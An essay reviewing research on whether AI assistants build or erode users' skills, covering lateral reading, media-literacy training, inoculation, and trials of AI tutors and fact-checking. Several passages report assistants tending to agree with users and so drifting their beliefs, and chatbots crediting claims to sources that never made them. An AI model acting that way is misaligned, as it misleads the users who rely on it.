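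Franklin returned to the subject with Stefan Herzog in a 2024 paper on boosting human competences with interpretable and explainable AI. Boosting works best when the AI's method is simple enough for people to use on their own. Herzog and Hertwig give a 2021 example in which researchers used machine learning to build a six-item checklist for doctors. It predicts that a patient will be readmitted within 30 days if at least three items apply, such as having been in hospital in the past year. The checklist was wrong 34% of the time, compared with 37% for a much more complicated model that nobody could follow. That error rate is still high, but a doctor who has learned the checklist can use it without a computer.

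### Noticing one's own confidence

Knowing how to check a claim is useful only if the user thinks to check it. Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, worry that long use of AI assistants will make users less likely to do so. They describe how a user and an AI system influence each other over many conversations, which they call entanglement. The user's beliefs shape her questions, the system adapts to her and tends to agree, and its replies shape what she asks next.

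The result can be drift, a gradual change in her beliefs or behavior that she may not notice. For instance, the supplement user might ask about the best dose one week, brands the next, and later whether to take it with food. Every answer could be accurate, yet by the end of the month she may feel sure the supplement works without seeing any new evidence that it does. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues stress that drift isn't always harmful, since people also learn gradually through repeated conversations.

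One proposed remedy is to improve people's metacognition, which means monitoring their own thinking and using what they notice to decide what to do next. The proposal includes four points where a simple routine could help.

| Point | Cue | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a conversation | The task could have real consequences | Decides whether to treat the AI as a tool, an adviser or a brainstorming partner, and plans to consult an independent source |
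| Checking confidence | She feels very sure, or the reply seems unusually persuasive | Asks for the strongest counterargument, or for the same content in a different style |
| Detecting drift | She keeps rephrasing the same question, or it is time for a weekly review | Pauses, or asks for alternatives and for reasons her framing might mislead her |
| Acting on the answer | She is about to act, and the stakes are more than trivial | Makes an independent check, and waits before acting if the stakes are high |

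The routines are easy to remember, but it is too early to assume they work. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues offer a framework rather than experimental results, and they call for studies that follow people across many conversations. The second routine is difficult because the user has to notice that she has become too confident, which people rarely do. Repeatedly rephrasing a question is a better cue because an assistant could detect it and point it out.

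Asking for the strongest counterargument could also backfire. A fluent assistant can produce a persuasive case against almost anything, including the safety of vaccines. A trial of this routine should therefore measure discernment, as trials of accuracy prompts do.

An assistant could test users' confidence more directly by asking a user, before it answers a factual question, for her own answer and how sure she is of it, and keeping a record. If only 13 of the 20 answers she was 90% sure about are right, she learns that she is overconfident. Asking for her answer first also adds friction, but the record is the part that might teach her something she can use elsewhere. The exercise works only for questions with well-established answers, because otherwise the assistant may be measuring how often she agrees with it.

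Learning about themselves can also help people spot attempts to influence them. Herzog and Hertwig describe a 2021 study in which people were better at recognising advertisements aimed at their personality type after answering eight questions about how extraverted they were. An assistant could ask such questions in a couple of minutes, but it would then hold the information an advertiser wants for targeting the user.

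### Self-nudging

People can also learn to change their own choice architecture, which Samuli Reijula and Ralph Hertwig call self-nudging. Someone who keeps chocolate out of sight at home uses the same principle as a canteen that puts fruit at eye level, but she has chosen both the goal and the method and can change either.

The phone app one sec makes users wait a few seconds whenever they try to open an app they have chosen to use less often. Herzog and Hertwig report that after six weeks, people opened those apps 57% less often and were more satisfied with their use of social media. These people had chosen to use one sec, so the result may not hold if a company imposes the same delay on everyone.

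Users can do something similar with custom instructions, which apply to every conversation. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues suggest telling the assistant to play devil's advocate, so the user doesn't have to remember to ask for counterarguments. The supplement user might tell it to put every risk in absolute numbers, or to ask what she thinks before it gives a verdict. Many people won't know that these instructions exist or what to write in them, so the assistant could suggest one when it would be useful.

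The suggestion is a boost if the assistant explains that people tend to favour whatever they read first and shows the user how to change the order, because she then learns something about her own judgement. If the assistant instead writes the instruction and switches it on without explaining why, it has only given her a new default. She may also forget an instruction she set months ago, and it will then influence her much as a designer's default would.

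The reversibility test gives a mixed result here. If the user deletes the instruction or moves to another assistant, its direct effect disappears, as with any nudge. But if she understood its purpose, she can write a new one or ask her doctor for absolute numbers.

### What assistants do at present

The large AI companies already offer teaching modes. Anthropic introduced a learning mode for Claude in April 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that July, and Google added Guided Learning to Gemini in August. In these modes, the assistant is supposed to guide the user through a problem with questions and explanations instead of answering straight away. The companies designed them mainly for students, and users have to turn them on. Someone who pastes in an article about a supplement is unlikely to think of herself as studying, so she will probably get an ordinary answer.

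*HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best available comparison of how far ordinary assistants encourage learning. The researchers tested 20 language models on six behaviours they think support people's control over their own lives, including "Encourage Learning". To test that behaviour, they used an AI model to write 500 messages from imaginary users, mostly students, who wanted help with a problem but asked not to be told the answer.

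Another model, OpenAI's o3, marked the replies. Each reply started with 10 points and lost 7 if it gave the final answer, 5 if it gave a method that required no thought and 4 if it asked no guiding questions, with smaller deductions for other faults. In one test, a student wanted to understand why a statistic called adjusted R-squared fell when she added variables to her analysis. Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested adding random variables to a small dataset and watching what happened, and scored 10. Claude 3 Haiku explained the reason directly and scored 0.

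The average score was 30.5%, and the best models, Grok-3 and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 48.3%. Typical replies gave a detailed explanation and then stated the answer, although the user had asked the model not to. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest this may be because developers train models to answer questions. These models are several generations old, so the scores are a poor guide to what current assistants do.

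It is also unclear how well the scores measure teaching. When 468 people marked a sample of the replies, their agreement with o3 on "Encourage Learning" was 0.29, the lowest for any of the six behaviours, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Part of the disagreement may reflect uncertainty about what helps people learn. A clear explanation that includes the answer scores badly, but some users may learn more from it than from a series of questions.

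The benchmark doesn't test whether assistants offer to teach someone who hasn't asked, which is what the supplement user would need. It also couldn't measure learning, because its users were imaginary. Only trials with real people, such as those of AI tutors, can show whether a reply that looks like good teaching helps users solve the next problem on their own.

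## Do lateral reading and media-literacy training work?

Researchers have tested several ways of teaching people to judge online claims, mostly in classrooms and without AI. An assistant could teach the same skills. The best-studied skill is lateral reading, which the supplement user practised when she left the article and looked up its publisher. Students who get several hours of lessons in it judge websites much better by the end. Shorter training has smaller effects, and few researchers have checked whether any gains last for months.

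### How fact-checkers judge a website

The method comes from *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017), which compared how ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates judged live websites while thinking aloud. One task was to compare articles about bullying from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members, and the American College of Pediatricians, which has a few hundred. The College broke away from the Academy in 2002 because it opposed adoption by same-sex couples.

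All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy's site more reliable. Half the historians didn't commit to either site, and 60% of the students preferred the College's. Seven of the historians did examine the references under the College's article, but they took them as a good sign even though the list included an online dictionary and two Yahoo blogs. The historians read vertically, meaning they stayed on the page and judged it by its contents and appearance.

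The fact-checkers spent about half a minute on the College's page before leaving it to find out who the College was. In a second task, one of them had to judge an article on minimumwage.com, which warned that higher wages would raise food prices and cost jobs. She worked as follows:

1. She glanced at the article for six seconds, then opened the site's "About" page, which named a parent organisation called the Employment Policies Institute.
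2. The institute's description of itself told her nothing useful, so she searched for its name in a new tab.
3. She read through the list of results before clicking on anything and skipped the first four. Researchers call this click restraint.
4. She opened a page that described the institute as a front for a public relations firm, then followed its citation to a radio report to check.
5. She went back to the article after a little over two minutes, having barely read it, and concluded that the site was pushing an agenda.

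The firm lobbies for restaurants and hotels. All ten fact-checkers traced the website to it, compared with six historians and 40% of the students.

Lateral reading requires a good search. One historian tried to look up minimumwage.com but put a space between "minimum" and "wage". The results all came from the organisation she was investigating, so she gave up and went back to reading the site.

The comparison was small, and the fact-checkers differed from the others in experience as well as method. They check sources for a living and probably knew better which search results to trust. The comparison therefore gave researchers an idea of what to teach, but they still had to find out whether beginners could learn it.

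### Lessons in schools and colleges

In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021) turned the fact-checkers' habits into six lessons of about an hour each. High school teachers taught the lessons over three months in a required government course. Civil Beat (2025) places the study in the public schools of Lincoln, Nebraska. The researchers compared 271 students who took the lessons with 228 who took the usual course.

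In one lesson, the teacher judges a website by its appearance, and the students then search for what others say about it. Wineburg and colleagues chose examples that look either more or less trustworthy than they are. The Against Malaria Foundation has a plain .com website that asks for money, which might look suspicious, but an organisation that rates charities considers it highly cost-effective. The other example is a doctor with more than 280,000 Twitter followers, but a search reveals that he sells dietary supplements and that the US Food and Drug Administration has repeatedly warned him about illegal health claims.

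Students who took the lessons improved significantly more than the others. Their scores roughly doubled, but *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022) reports that they still earned only half the available points. The researchers wrote the lessons and trained the teachers, so a school that only downloaded the materials might do worse.

*Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar trial at an American university. Four instructors each taught the same civics course with and without lateral reading lessons. In total, 136 students took the lessons and 94 did not. The lessons took six class sessions, plus homework. About two weeks after the last session, students rated how much they trusted four pieces of online content, such as a clinic's page about treating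 cancer with baking soda, and explained why. Those who had taken the lessons both read laterally and reached the right verdict on an average of 1.07 of the four pieces, compared with 0.03 for the others.

These figures probably exaggerate the gain in accuracy. A student who rightly distrusted the baking soda treatment without looking it up didn't count as a success, so the comparison mainly shows that the lessons got students to search. Even after six sessions, students searched successfully only about a quarter of the time.

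Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues report in *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies* that younger students can learn the method too, but only 316 of the 2,278 Canadian students who took the course were in classes with a matched control group. McGrew (2023), who helped develop the method, reviewed the research and found evidence of improvement at every age from primary school to adulthood. The method also seems teachable without a teacher. *Lateral reading* (2021) describes an online course that college students took in their own time, after which they read laterally more often. Such a course is closer than classroom teaching to what an assistant could offer.

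### Short lessons and fading effects

Most people who ask an assistant about an article won't take six hours of lessons, but they might read a tip. *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* (Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues, 2022) reports two online experiments that tested such a tip with 5,387 people. Each participant saw a Facebook post on a scientific topic, such as nutrition or climate change, and rated how valid its claims were. They could leave the page to search before giving their rating. Some participants saw a pop-up before the post that advised them to read laterally and look beyond the first search results.

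The pop-up led more people to use these techniques, but it improved their accuracy only when the source was unknown. The researchers also offered some participants double pay for a correct answer, which improved accuracy overall, and people who had both the pop-up and the offer did better still. Lack of motivation is therefore part of the problem, and a tip alone does little to fix that. The supplement user is a good candidate for a tip because she has already made the effort to ask.

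Panizza and colleagues measured the pop-up's effect straight away. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*, a trial published in July 2026, also tested people two weeks later. Its 2,666 participants were a representative sample of German adults. Some learned to investigate the source of a news story, others learned to search for evidence about the claim itself, and a control group learned neither. Both kinds of training slightly improved discernment, though some of the gains were too small to distinguish from chance. After two weeks, the trained groups were no longer measurably better than the control group.

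The trained participants' advantage disappeared within two weeks, which by the reversibility test suggests they hadn't gained a lasting skill. But they hadn't necessarily forgotten anything, because discernment had risen in all three groups by then. The other participants may have caught up, perhaps because the first session had made them think about how to judge news.

Nygren and Efimova (2025), in *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, found no significant benefit from a fact-checking workshop three months after students took it. They followed 459 students at a Swedish school, some of whom spent about half an hour on the workshop and then discussed it with their teacher. An earlier study had found that the same workshop had a substantial effect a few days afterwards (*d* = 0.65). Three months later, 13% of those who took it said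 they had used Google, a reverse image search or another tool during the test, almost the same as the 12% before the workshop.

The Swedish trial could have missed a modest effect because its control group had only 79 students and its fact-checking test used just two Facebook posts. But these limits don't easily explain why the students failed to look anything up. They may have remembered what lateral reading is without getting into the habit of doing it.

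Nygren and Efimova recommend repeated practice spaced over time. An assistant could provide this more easily than a school. It could remind the user to check the publisher the next time she pastes in an article from an unfamiliar website, and stop once she does so unprompted. It could also reach people who have had no lessons. According to *The Potential for Media Literacy* (2025), a survey of 11 countries found that only 9% of Europeans aged 16 to 70 had received such training.

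*Debunking “Fake News” on Social Media* (Berger, Kerkhof and colleagues, 2023) compared a short media-literacy lesson with fact checks of particular stories. The fact checks helped people judge only the stories they corrected, while the lesson also helped them judge other stories, both immediately and two weeks later.

### Tips and inoculation

Many media-literacy programmes ask less of people than lateral reading does. In 2017, Facebook published tips for spotting false news, such as being sceptical of headlines, looking into the source and watching for odd formatting. In a 2020 study, Andrew Guess and colleagues tested these tips in the United States and India. Among Americans, the share who rated a false headline as accurate fell from 32% to 24%. Discernment rose by 26.5% in the American sample and by 17.5% in a highly educated online sample in India.

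The American gain was still measurable several weeks later, but the Indian one was not. The tips had no effect on a third group, from a largely rural part of northern India where few people used social media. A tip such as "investigate the source" may be too brief for someone who has never done it. The schoolchildren in Nebraska needed several lessons to learn how to do it.

Inoculation teaches people to recognise manipulation techniques. It is named after vaccination because it shows people a weakened example of a misleading argument and explains the trick before they meet a real one. In a 2022 study, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues made five videos, each about 90 seconds long, on emotional language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. In six experiments with 6,464 people, those who watched a video became better at spotting the technique it described.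 The researchers then ran videos as advertisements on YouTube. Viewers who were asked a test question within a day were about 5% better at recognising the technique than people who hadn't seen the advertisement.

This is a small effect, though YouTube can show an advertisement to millions of people cheaply. The larger difficulty is that spotting manipulation doesn't always reveal whether a claim is true. A charity may describe a real famine in highly emotional language, while the supplement article makes its claim calmly and includes a percentage. None of the five videos would help the user judge that claim, but looking up the publisher or asking "half of what?" would.

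### Does training make people doubt true claims?

Critics of media-literacy training argue that some of it just teaches people to say "false" more often. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham made this argument in 2023 about two inoculation games, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, in which players learn about misinformation by producing it. They reanalysed five earlier studies using a method from signal detection theory that measures the ability to tell true from false separately from a general tendency to favour one answer.

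Suppose players rate headlines for reliability from 1 to 7. For each cut-off, the researcher calculates the shares of true and false headlines that score above it, and plots one share against the other. If a game only makes players more suspicious, all their ratings fall and the points slide along the same curve. If it makes them more discerning, the curve itself moves, because they accept more true headlines at any given rate of accepting false ones.

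Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that the points had mostly slid along the curve. When the true and false items were comparable, players were no better at telling them apart, but they rated more of everything as false. Studies with few true items can easily miss this. When Nygren and Efimova tested *Bad News*, for example, they followed earlier research and showed students three misleading tweets and one credible one. A student who distrusted all four would have looked like a success on three of them. (In their trial, the game had no significant long-term effect on any of the four.)

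In defence of inoculation, Johannes Leder and colleagues, including some of the games' developers, reported in 2024 that players did become more discerning when they practised on true and false examples afterwards and learned which they had got right. In 2025, Almog Simchon and colleagues applied signal detection methods to 33 inoculation experiments with about 37,000 participants and concluded that inoculation generally improves discernment without making people more suspicious overall. Those experiments covered many kinds of inoculation, so particular games may still have failed.

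The criticism also applies to interventions other than games. Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested fact checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation in experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones. Guess and colleagues had noticed the same side effect of Facebook's tips, although the tips reduced belief in false headlines more than in true ones.

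Even so, the trade-off may not be worthwhile. Suppose some tips reduce acceptance of false headlines by 8 percentage points, as Facebook's did in the United States, and acceptance of true headlines by 2 points. Someone who follows the tips makes fewer mistakes only if more than a fifth of the headlines she sees are false. The share is probably lower for most people, because they get most of their news from established outlets. For them, the tips would do more harm than good unless believing a falsehood is much worse than doubting a truth.

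Hoes also tested a remedy in a 2024 experiment with Sacha Altay and Andrea De Angelis. The 3,919 participants saw tips that encouraged scepticism towards false news, tips that encouraged trust in reliable news, or a mixture. All three improved discernment. The sceptical tips mainly reduced acceptance of false news, the trusting tips increased acceptance of true news, and the mixture did both. The mixture also worked best when three-quarters of the news was true, the most realistic proportion they tried.

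Lateral reading should be less prone to this problem because a search can also count in an article's favour, as it did for the malaria charity. A tip about odd formatting can only count against an article, and plenty of true articles have spelling mistakes or sensational headlines. McGrew's review reports that lessons help people recognise credible information as well as misinformation. The German trial also found no sign of a backfire. Participants who learned to check sources came to trust unreliable outlets less, and those who learned to search for evidence came to trust reliable ones more.

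An assistant that teaches people to check claims should therefore let them practise on true claims as often as false ones. If every claim in the exercises is false, users can answer "false" each time and be right without learning to check anything.

### When searching makes things worse

Searching for a false story can also lead people to believe it. Kevin Aslett and colleagues showed this in five experiments published in *Nature* in 2024. In the first, participants rated news articles within two days of publication, and the researchers encouraged a random half to search online before deciding. Those who searched were 19% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. The effect also appeared with articles several months old.

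To find out why, Aslett and colleagues recorded which search results participants saw in their final experiment. The increase in belief was concentrated among people whose search engine returned low-quality sources. Reliable outlets often ignore a false story, at least at first, so the only pages that mention it are the ones spreading it. Researchers call this gap a data void. People were more likely to encounter one if they pasted the article's headline or web address into the search box, because sites that repeat a false story tend to repeat its wording.

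The harm from searching depends on how often it returns poor results. Suppose that 30% of readers would believe a false story without searching, 20% would believe it after getting good results, and 60% would believe it after getting poor ones. Searching then lowers belief by 10 percentage points when the results are good and raises it by 30 when they are poor, so it helps overall only if fewer than a quarter of searches return poor results.

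Aslett and colleagues' finding doesn't contradict the classroom trials, because they didn't train anyone. Their participants mostly looked for more information about the story, whereas a fact-checker looks first into the source. A new claim may have no independent coverage, but the website that published it often has a history. The fact-checker who investigated minimumwage.com also skipped the first four search results, a habit that untrained searchers lack.

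The experiments do show that "look it up" is bad advice on its own. If the supplement user searches for the product's name and "halves the risk of stroke", she may get ten results from people who sell it. A better search would combine the company's name with a word such as "owner" or "complaints", or the active ingredient with "systematic review". An assistant that teaches lateral reading should teach users how to phrase a search and which results to skip.

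Choosing among results requires some knowledge too. Nygren and Efimova cite research in which people who read laterally without knowing much about current events ended up with "evidence" from poor sources. A short list of reliable places to start would help a beginner, but somebody has to decide which institutions belong on it.

### Checking a source by asking a chatbot

Lateral reading was designed for search engines that return a list of links. Many people now read an AI summary above the links, or ask a chatbot whether a website is reliable. The chatbot may follow the fact-checker's steps, searching for the publisher and comparing what others say. Users get a verdict in seconds, which removes the main obstacle in the Swedish school, where hardly anyone bothered to look. But they no longer see who said what unless they open the sources.

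Few people open the sources cited in AI summaries. The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI summary, they clicked on a search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it had none. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits. Google may show summaries mainly for simple questions that need no further reading, so the summaries may not have caused the whole difference. Still, the difference fits the experiment described earlier, in which people opened fewer results when the page included a ready answer.

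This matters if the summary misreports its sources. In a study that the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and serious sourcing problems in 31%, such as claims credited to outlets that hadn't made them. A user who trusts an answer because it cites a respected broadcaster won't catch this error unless she opens the link.

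Chatbots were also poor at finding the original version of a text, a skill that Brodsky and colleagues taught. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools extracts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, usually without expressing doubt. Developers have since replaced most of the models in both studies, so current assistants may do considerably better.

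A chatbot's verdicts don't always improve people's judgement, even when they are usually right. In an experiment that Matthew DeVerna and colleagues published in 2024, participants judged political headlines with the help of fact checks from an early version of ChatGPT. It correctly identified most of the false headlines, but it was unsure about many of the true ones. On average, the fact checks did not make participants better at telling true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when it said it was unsure.

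Better models will make fewer mistakes, but a user who checks everything through one assistant still has only one source. Lateral reading works because the sources a reader consults are independent of the article she is checking and, ideally, of each other. If an assistant has told a user that a supplement works, asking it "Are you sure?" is vertical reading, because she is still relying on the source she wants to check. A second chatbot is a better check, but it isn't fully independent if both have drawn on the same company's press release.

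Users can adapt the fact-checkers' routine fairly easily. The supplement user could ask the assistant who owns the website and what independent medical bodies say about the ingredient, then open one of the cited pages and check that it supports the answer. This takes perhaps a minute and would catch both invented and misreported sources. The fact-checker did the same when she followed a citation to the radio report instead of relying on the first page's account of it.

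Designers could make that check easier by placing the relevant sentence from each source beside the claim it supports. They could also have the assistant show the searches it ran and explain why it ignored the top results. A user who sees that it searched for the company's name rather than the article's headline could do the same in her own searches. It is not yet clear whether users would do this. Researchers could test it by showing these details to half of a group of users for a month, then asking everyone to judge an unfamiliar website without the assistant.

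## Does help from an AI leave users more skilled or less?

Researchers can apply the reversibility test to an assistant by taking it away and giving its users new problems. The results may suggest that the assistant worked as a boost, or that it built no lasting skill. Users may also do worse than if they had never had the assistant's help, because relying on it weakened their skills or replaced practice that would have built them.

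In the trials so far, people who could get ready-made answers from an AI have usually done worse on their own afterwards than people who practised without it. Some designs that made users do part of the work avoided most of this harm, and one kind of explanation improved people's skills. But most of the tests came within minutes or days of the help.

### Ready answers and hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, which compared three ways of practising in mathematics classes at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms spent four 90-minute sessions on topics that made up about 15% of the semester's curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

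One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which was built with teachers' input and guided students with hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication.

GPT Base improved students' practice work, but when the researchers took it away, those students got grades 17% lower than students who had never had it. Bastani and colleagues write that the students had used it as a "crutch". GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm, but its students only ended up close to those who had used textbooks. Because GPT Tutor had both hints and teachers' input, the trial can't show which of them made the difference.

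Adults learning a professional skill had a similar problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write all the code for them. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The developers who had the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (*d* = 0.74) and were not significantly faster. (The paper reports a 17% difference, although 4.15 is closer to 15% of 27.) The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The developers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them how.

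Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the people with AI into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wrote all their code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| They asked a question or two, then left the coding to it | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| They repeatedly had it find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| They asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
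| They asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| It wrote the code, then they asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People in the first and last groups worked in almost the same way, except that the last group also asked about the code they received. The 47-point difference between the groups is weak evidence for the effect of these follow-up questions, because the last group contained only two people, and they chose to ask. Developers who want to understand a library may learn more about it however they use an assistant.

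Help from an AI may also make people give up sooner. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematics and reading. AI improved their results while they had it, but without it they did significantly worse and were more likely to stop trying. The proposed explanation is that people come to expect immediate answers and get less practice working through difficulty. If so, this could also affect how people check claims, since lateral reading takes some patience.

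### Compared with what?

Some results are encouraging. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people on four areas of mathematics. Those who received help written by ChatGPT made learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help. They also gained more than people who received hints from human tutors, but that difference was not statistically significant.

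This conflicts with the Turkish trial less than it seems to, because the control groups differed. The Turkish students without AI had their textbooks and notes, whereas the control group in the ChatGPT experiment had no help. People could easily learn more with an AI than with no help, but less than they would from a textbook.

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes two measures for trials in which people check claims with an AI. The epistemic transfer effect (ETE) measures what earlier help changes later, when people judge new claims without AI:

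ETE = later accuracy after practice with the AI − later accuracy after some other activity

The tool-removal cost (TRC) measures what the AI adds at the moment of use:

TRC = present accuracy with the AI − present accuracy without it

In Trattner's invented example, people later judge 70% of new claims correctly whether they practised with an AI or without one, and 60% if they did something unrelated. The ETE is then 0 points compared with practising alone and +10 compared with not practising. Suppose the TRC is 20 points. These people still do as well on their own as people who never had the AI, so the 20 points are not a loss of skill. Trattner calls this pattern "verification on loan". The AI makes people more accurate while they have it, but leaves them no more skilled than ordinary practice would have.

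Both measures require researchers to randomly choose who gets the AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. The help may have held them back, but weaker solvers may also have been more likely to ask for it.

### Learning to spot false news

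The closest test of the supplement user's situation is a month-long experiment on false news, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025). In it, 67 British and American adults judged whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, they judged four items alone, discussed them with GPT-4o, judged them again, and then judged new items alone. The AI searched the web and argued for the right answer. The researchers had already removed the items it got wrong, so participants had good reason to trust it.

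Participants were about 21 points more accurate with the AI than before they talked to it. But on the new items they judged just after talking to it, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first. This decline came almost entirely from fake items, with accuracy falling over the four weeks by roughly 26 points on fakes and 3 on real news. Participants therefore became less discerning, accepting many more fakes and about as much real news as before.

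Accuracy at the start of each session measures lasting skill better, because two weeks had passed since the last conversation. It fell by 6.8 points over the month, a drop that was not statistically significant. Rani and colleagues suggest that the larger drop after each conversation reflects tiredness or a short-lived dependence on the AI, from which people partly recovered between sessions.

The study is better evidence that the conversations built no lasting skill than that they damaged one. It had no control group that judged the same news without ever talking to an AI. Paid participants might have lost interest by the third session anyway, and if a group without AI had declined even more, the conversations would have helped. Of the 105 people who began the study, the analysis also left out 38, most of whom had dropped out.

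Users are poor judges of whether they have learned anything. Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 participants as "progressive learners", who began sceptical of the AI and grew more confident in it. One complained in the first session that the AI didn't cite its sources, but by the last session he said it had taught him to compare several credible ones. A company that surveyed its users would hear many such reports even if the users' accuracy hadn't improved.

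### Asking questions instead of explaining

If ready answers teach little, an assistant might do better to ask questions. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of this idea. According to the MIT Media Lab, 210 people judged whether statements were logically valid. Some received AI explanations, some received the same kind of help reworded as questions, and others received no feedback. Those who got questions were best at spotting flawed statements.

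In the supplement case, an assistant might explain, "This claim is weak because it rests on one trial," or it might ask, "If one trial finds fewer strokes, does it follow that the supplement prevents them?" The question points to the same weakness but leaves the user to draw the conclusion. Participants could see the questions while they judged each statement, so the experiment shows that questions worked as a short-term boost. It doesn't show whether people would later ask themselves similar questions.

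No direct replication seems to have appeared, and later evidence is mixed. In the false-news experiment, people whose conversations included guiding questions tended to do slightly worse on fakes while they had the AI (a correlation of −0.18) but better on new fakes afterwards (0.29). People whom the AI asked how confident they were tended to do worse afterwards (−0.42). However, these correlations come from a search through 21 conversational strategies, and a search that wide will often turn up a few by chance.

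Trattner describes a larger randomised study in which 552 American adults practised on ten health claims. One group saw the AI's verdict first, a second had to judge the evidence before seeing the verdict, and a third practised with sources but no AI. Making people judge first is a form of the friction that reduced over-reliance in the meal experiment. About eight days later, 474 of the participants judged 16 new claims using evidence cards but no AI.

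Judging the evidence first did not detectably help. People who did so had 21% lower odds of judging a new claim correctly than people who saw the verdict first (95% confidence interval: 38% lower to almost exactly equal). This result is inconclusive, but it does not support the assumption that making users commit to an answer teaches them to find better ones.

Explanations can also teach if they address the mistake a person is likely to make. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), the AI compared its reasoning with the answer people would probably give and explained the difference. People who saw these explanations while recommending exercises made better decisions on their own immediately afterwards than people who saw ordinary one-sided explanations. An assistant could do this for the supplement by saying, "You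 might take 'halves the risk' to mean a large benefit, but the risk fell only from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000."

Whether help from an AI leaves a user more skilled seems to depend on whether she practises or corrects a step that she will need again. Trattner similarly warns designers not to assume that more activity means more learning. A user learns little from answering a question by guessing, but may learn a good deal from an explanation that exposes her error.

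### A changed belief is not a new skill

Conversations with an AI can change beliefs for months. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. The AI asked for their reasons and responded with evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect persisted two months later. The study's data now has a correction archive, so the exact figures may need revising.

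The general finding that conversations with an AI can reduce conspiracy beliefs looks fairly secure. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations also work when people think they are talking to a human. A separate group, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), reports in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that they work on conspiracy theories about health. The method also stands up well to the objection that persuasion bypasses reason. Rani and colleagues report that the effect disappeared in follow-up work when the AI tried to persuade people without giving them counterevidence.

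But a lasting change of belief doesn't make these conversations boosts, just as a lasting doubt about the supplement wouldn't make the consensus-first reply a boost. Someone who learns that a document was forged may reject the theory built on it for the rest of her life and still be fooled by the next forgery.

Costello and colleagues found that participants also came to believe less in conspiracy theories they hadn't discussed, which hints at a broader effect. The participants may have learned to look for missing evidence, which would be a skill. Or they may have become more sceptical of all conspiracy theories, which would lower their belief in unfounded ones without helping them recognise a real conspiracy. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to test how well people distinguish true from false claims they haven't seen before.

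The false-news experiment came close to doing this, because Rani and colleagues adapted their AI instructions from the conspiracy study. When participants started out wrong about an item, they changed their minds in 81% of conversations. Yet two weeks later they were no better at judging new items. Fake news pictures and conspiracy theories differ enough that this doesn't settle what the conspiracy believers learned, but it shows that an AI can repeatedly correct people's beliefs without teaching them to do it themselves.

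*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) offers an explanation. Someone who copies a verdict gets little practice at judging. A rule about how evidence bears on a claim can carry over to other topics because it doesn't depend on the subject. One such rule is to check whether the people in a study are the people the claim is about. If the supplement trial enrolled only patients who had already had a stroke, it is weak evidence about healthy readers. The same check works for claims about a diet or a teaching method, and it can support a claim as well as weaken it. The theory predicts that such rules should transfer, but no results yet show that they do.

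### Longer use and newer models

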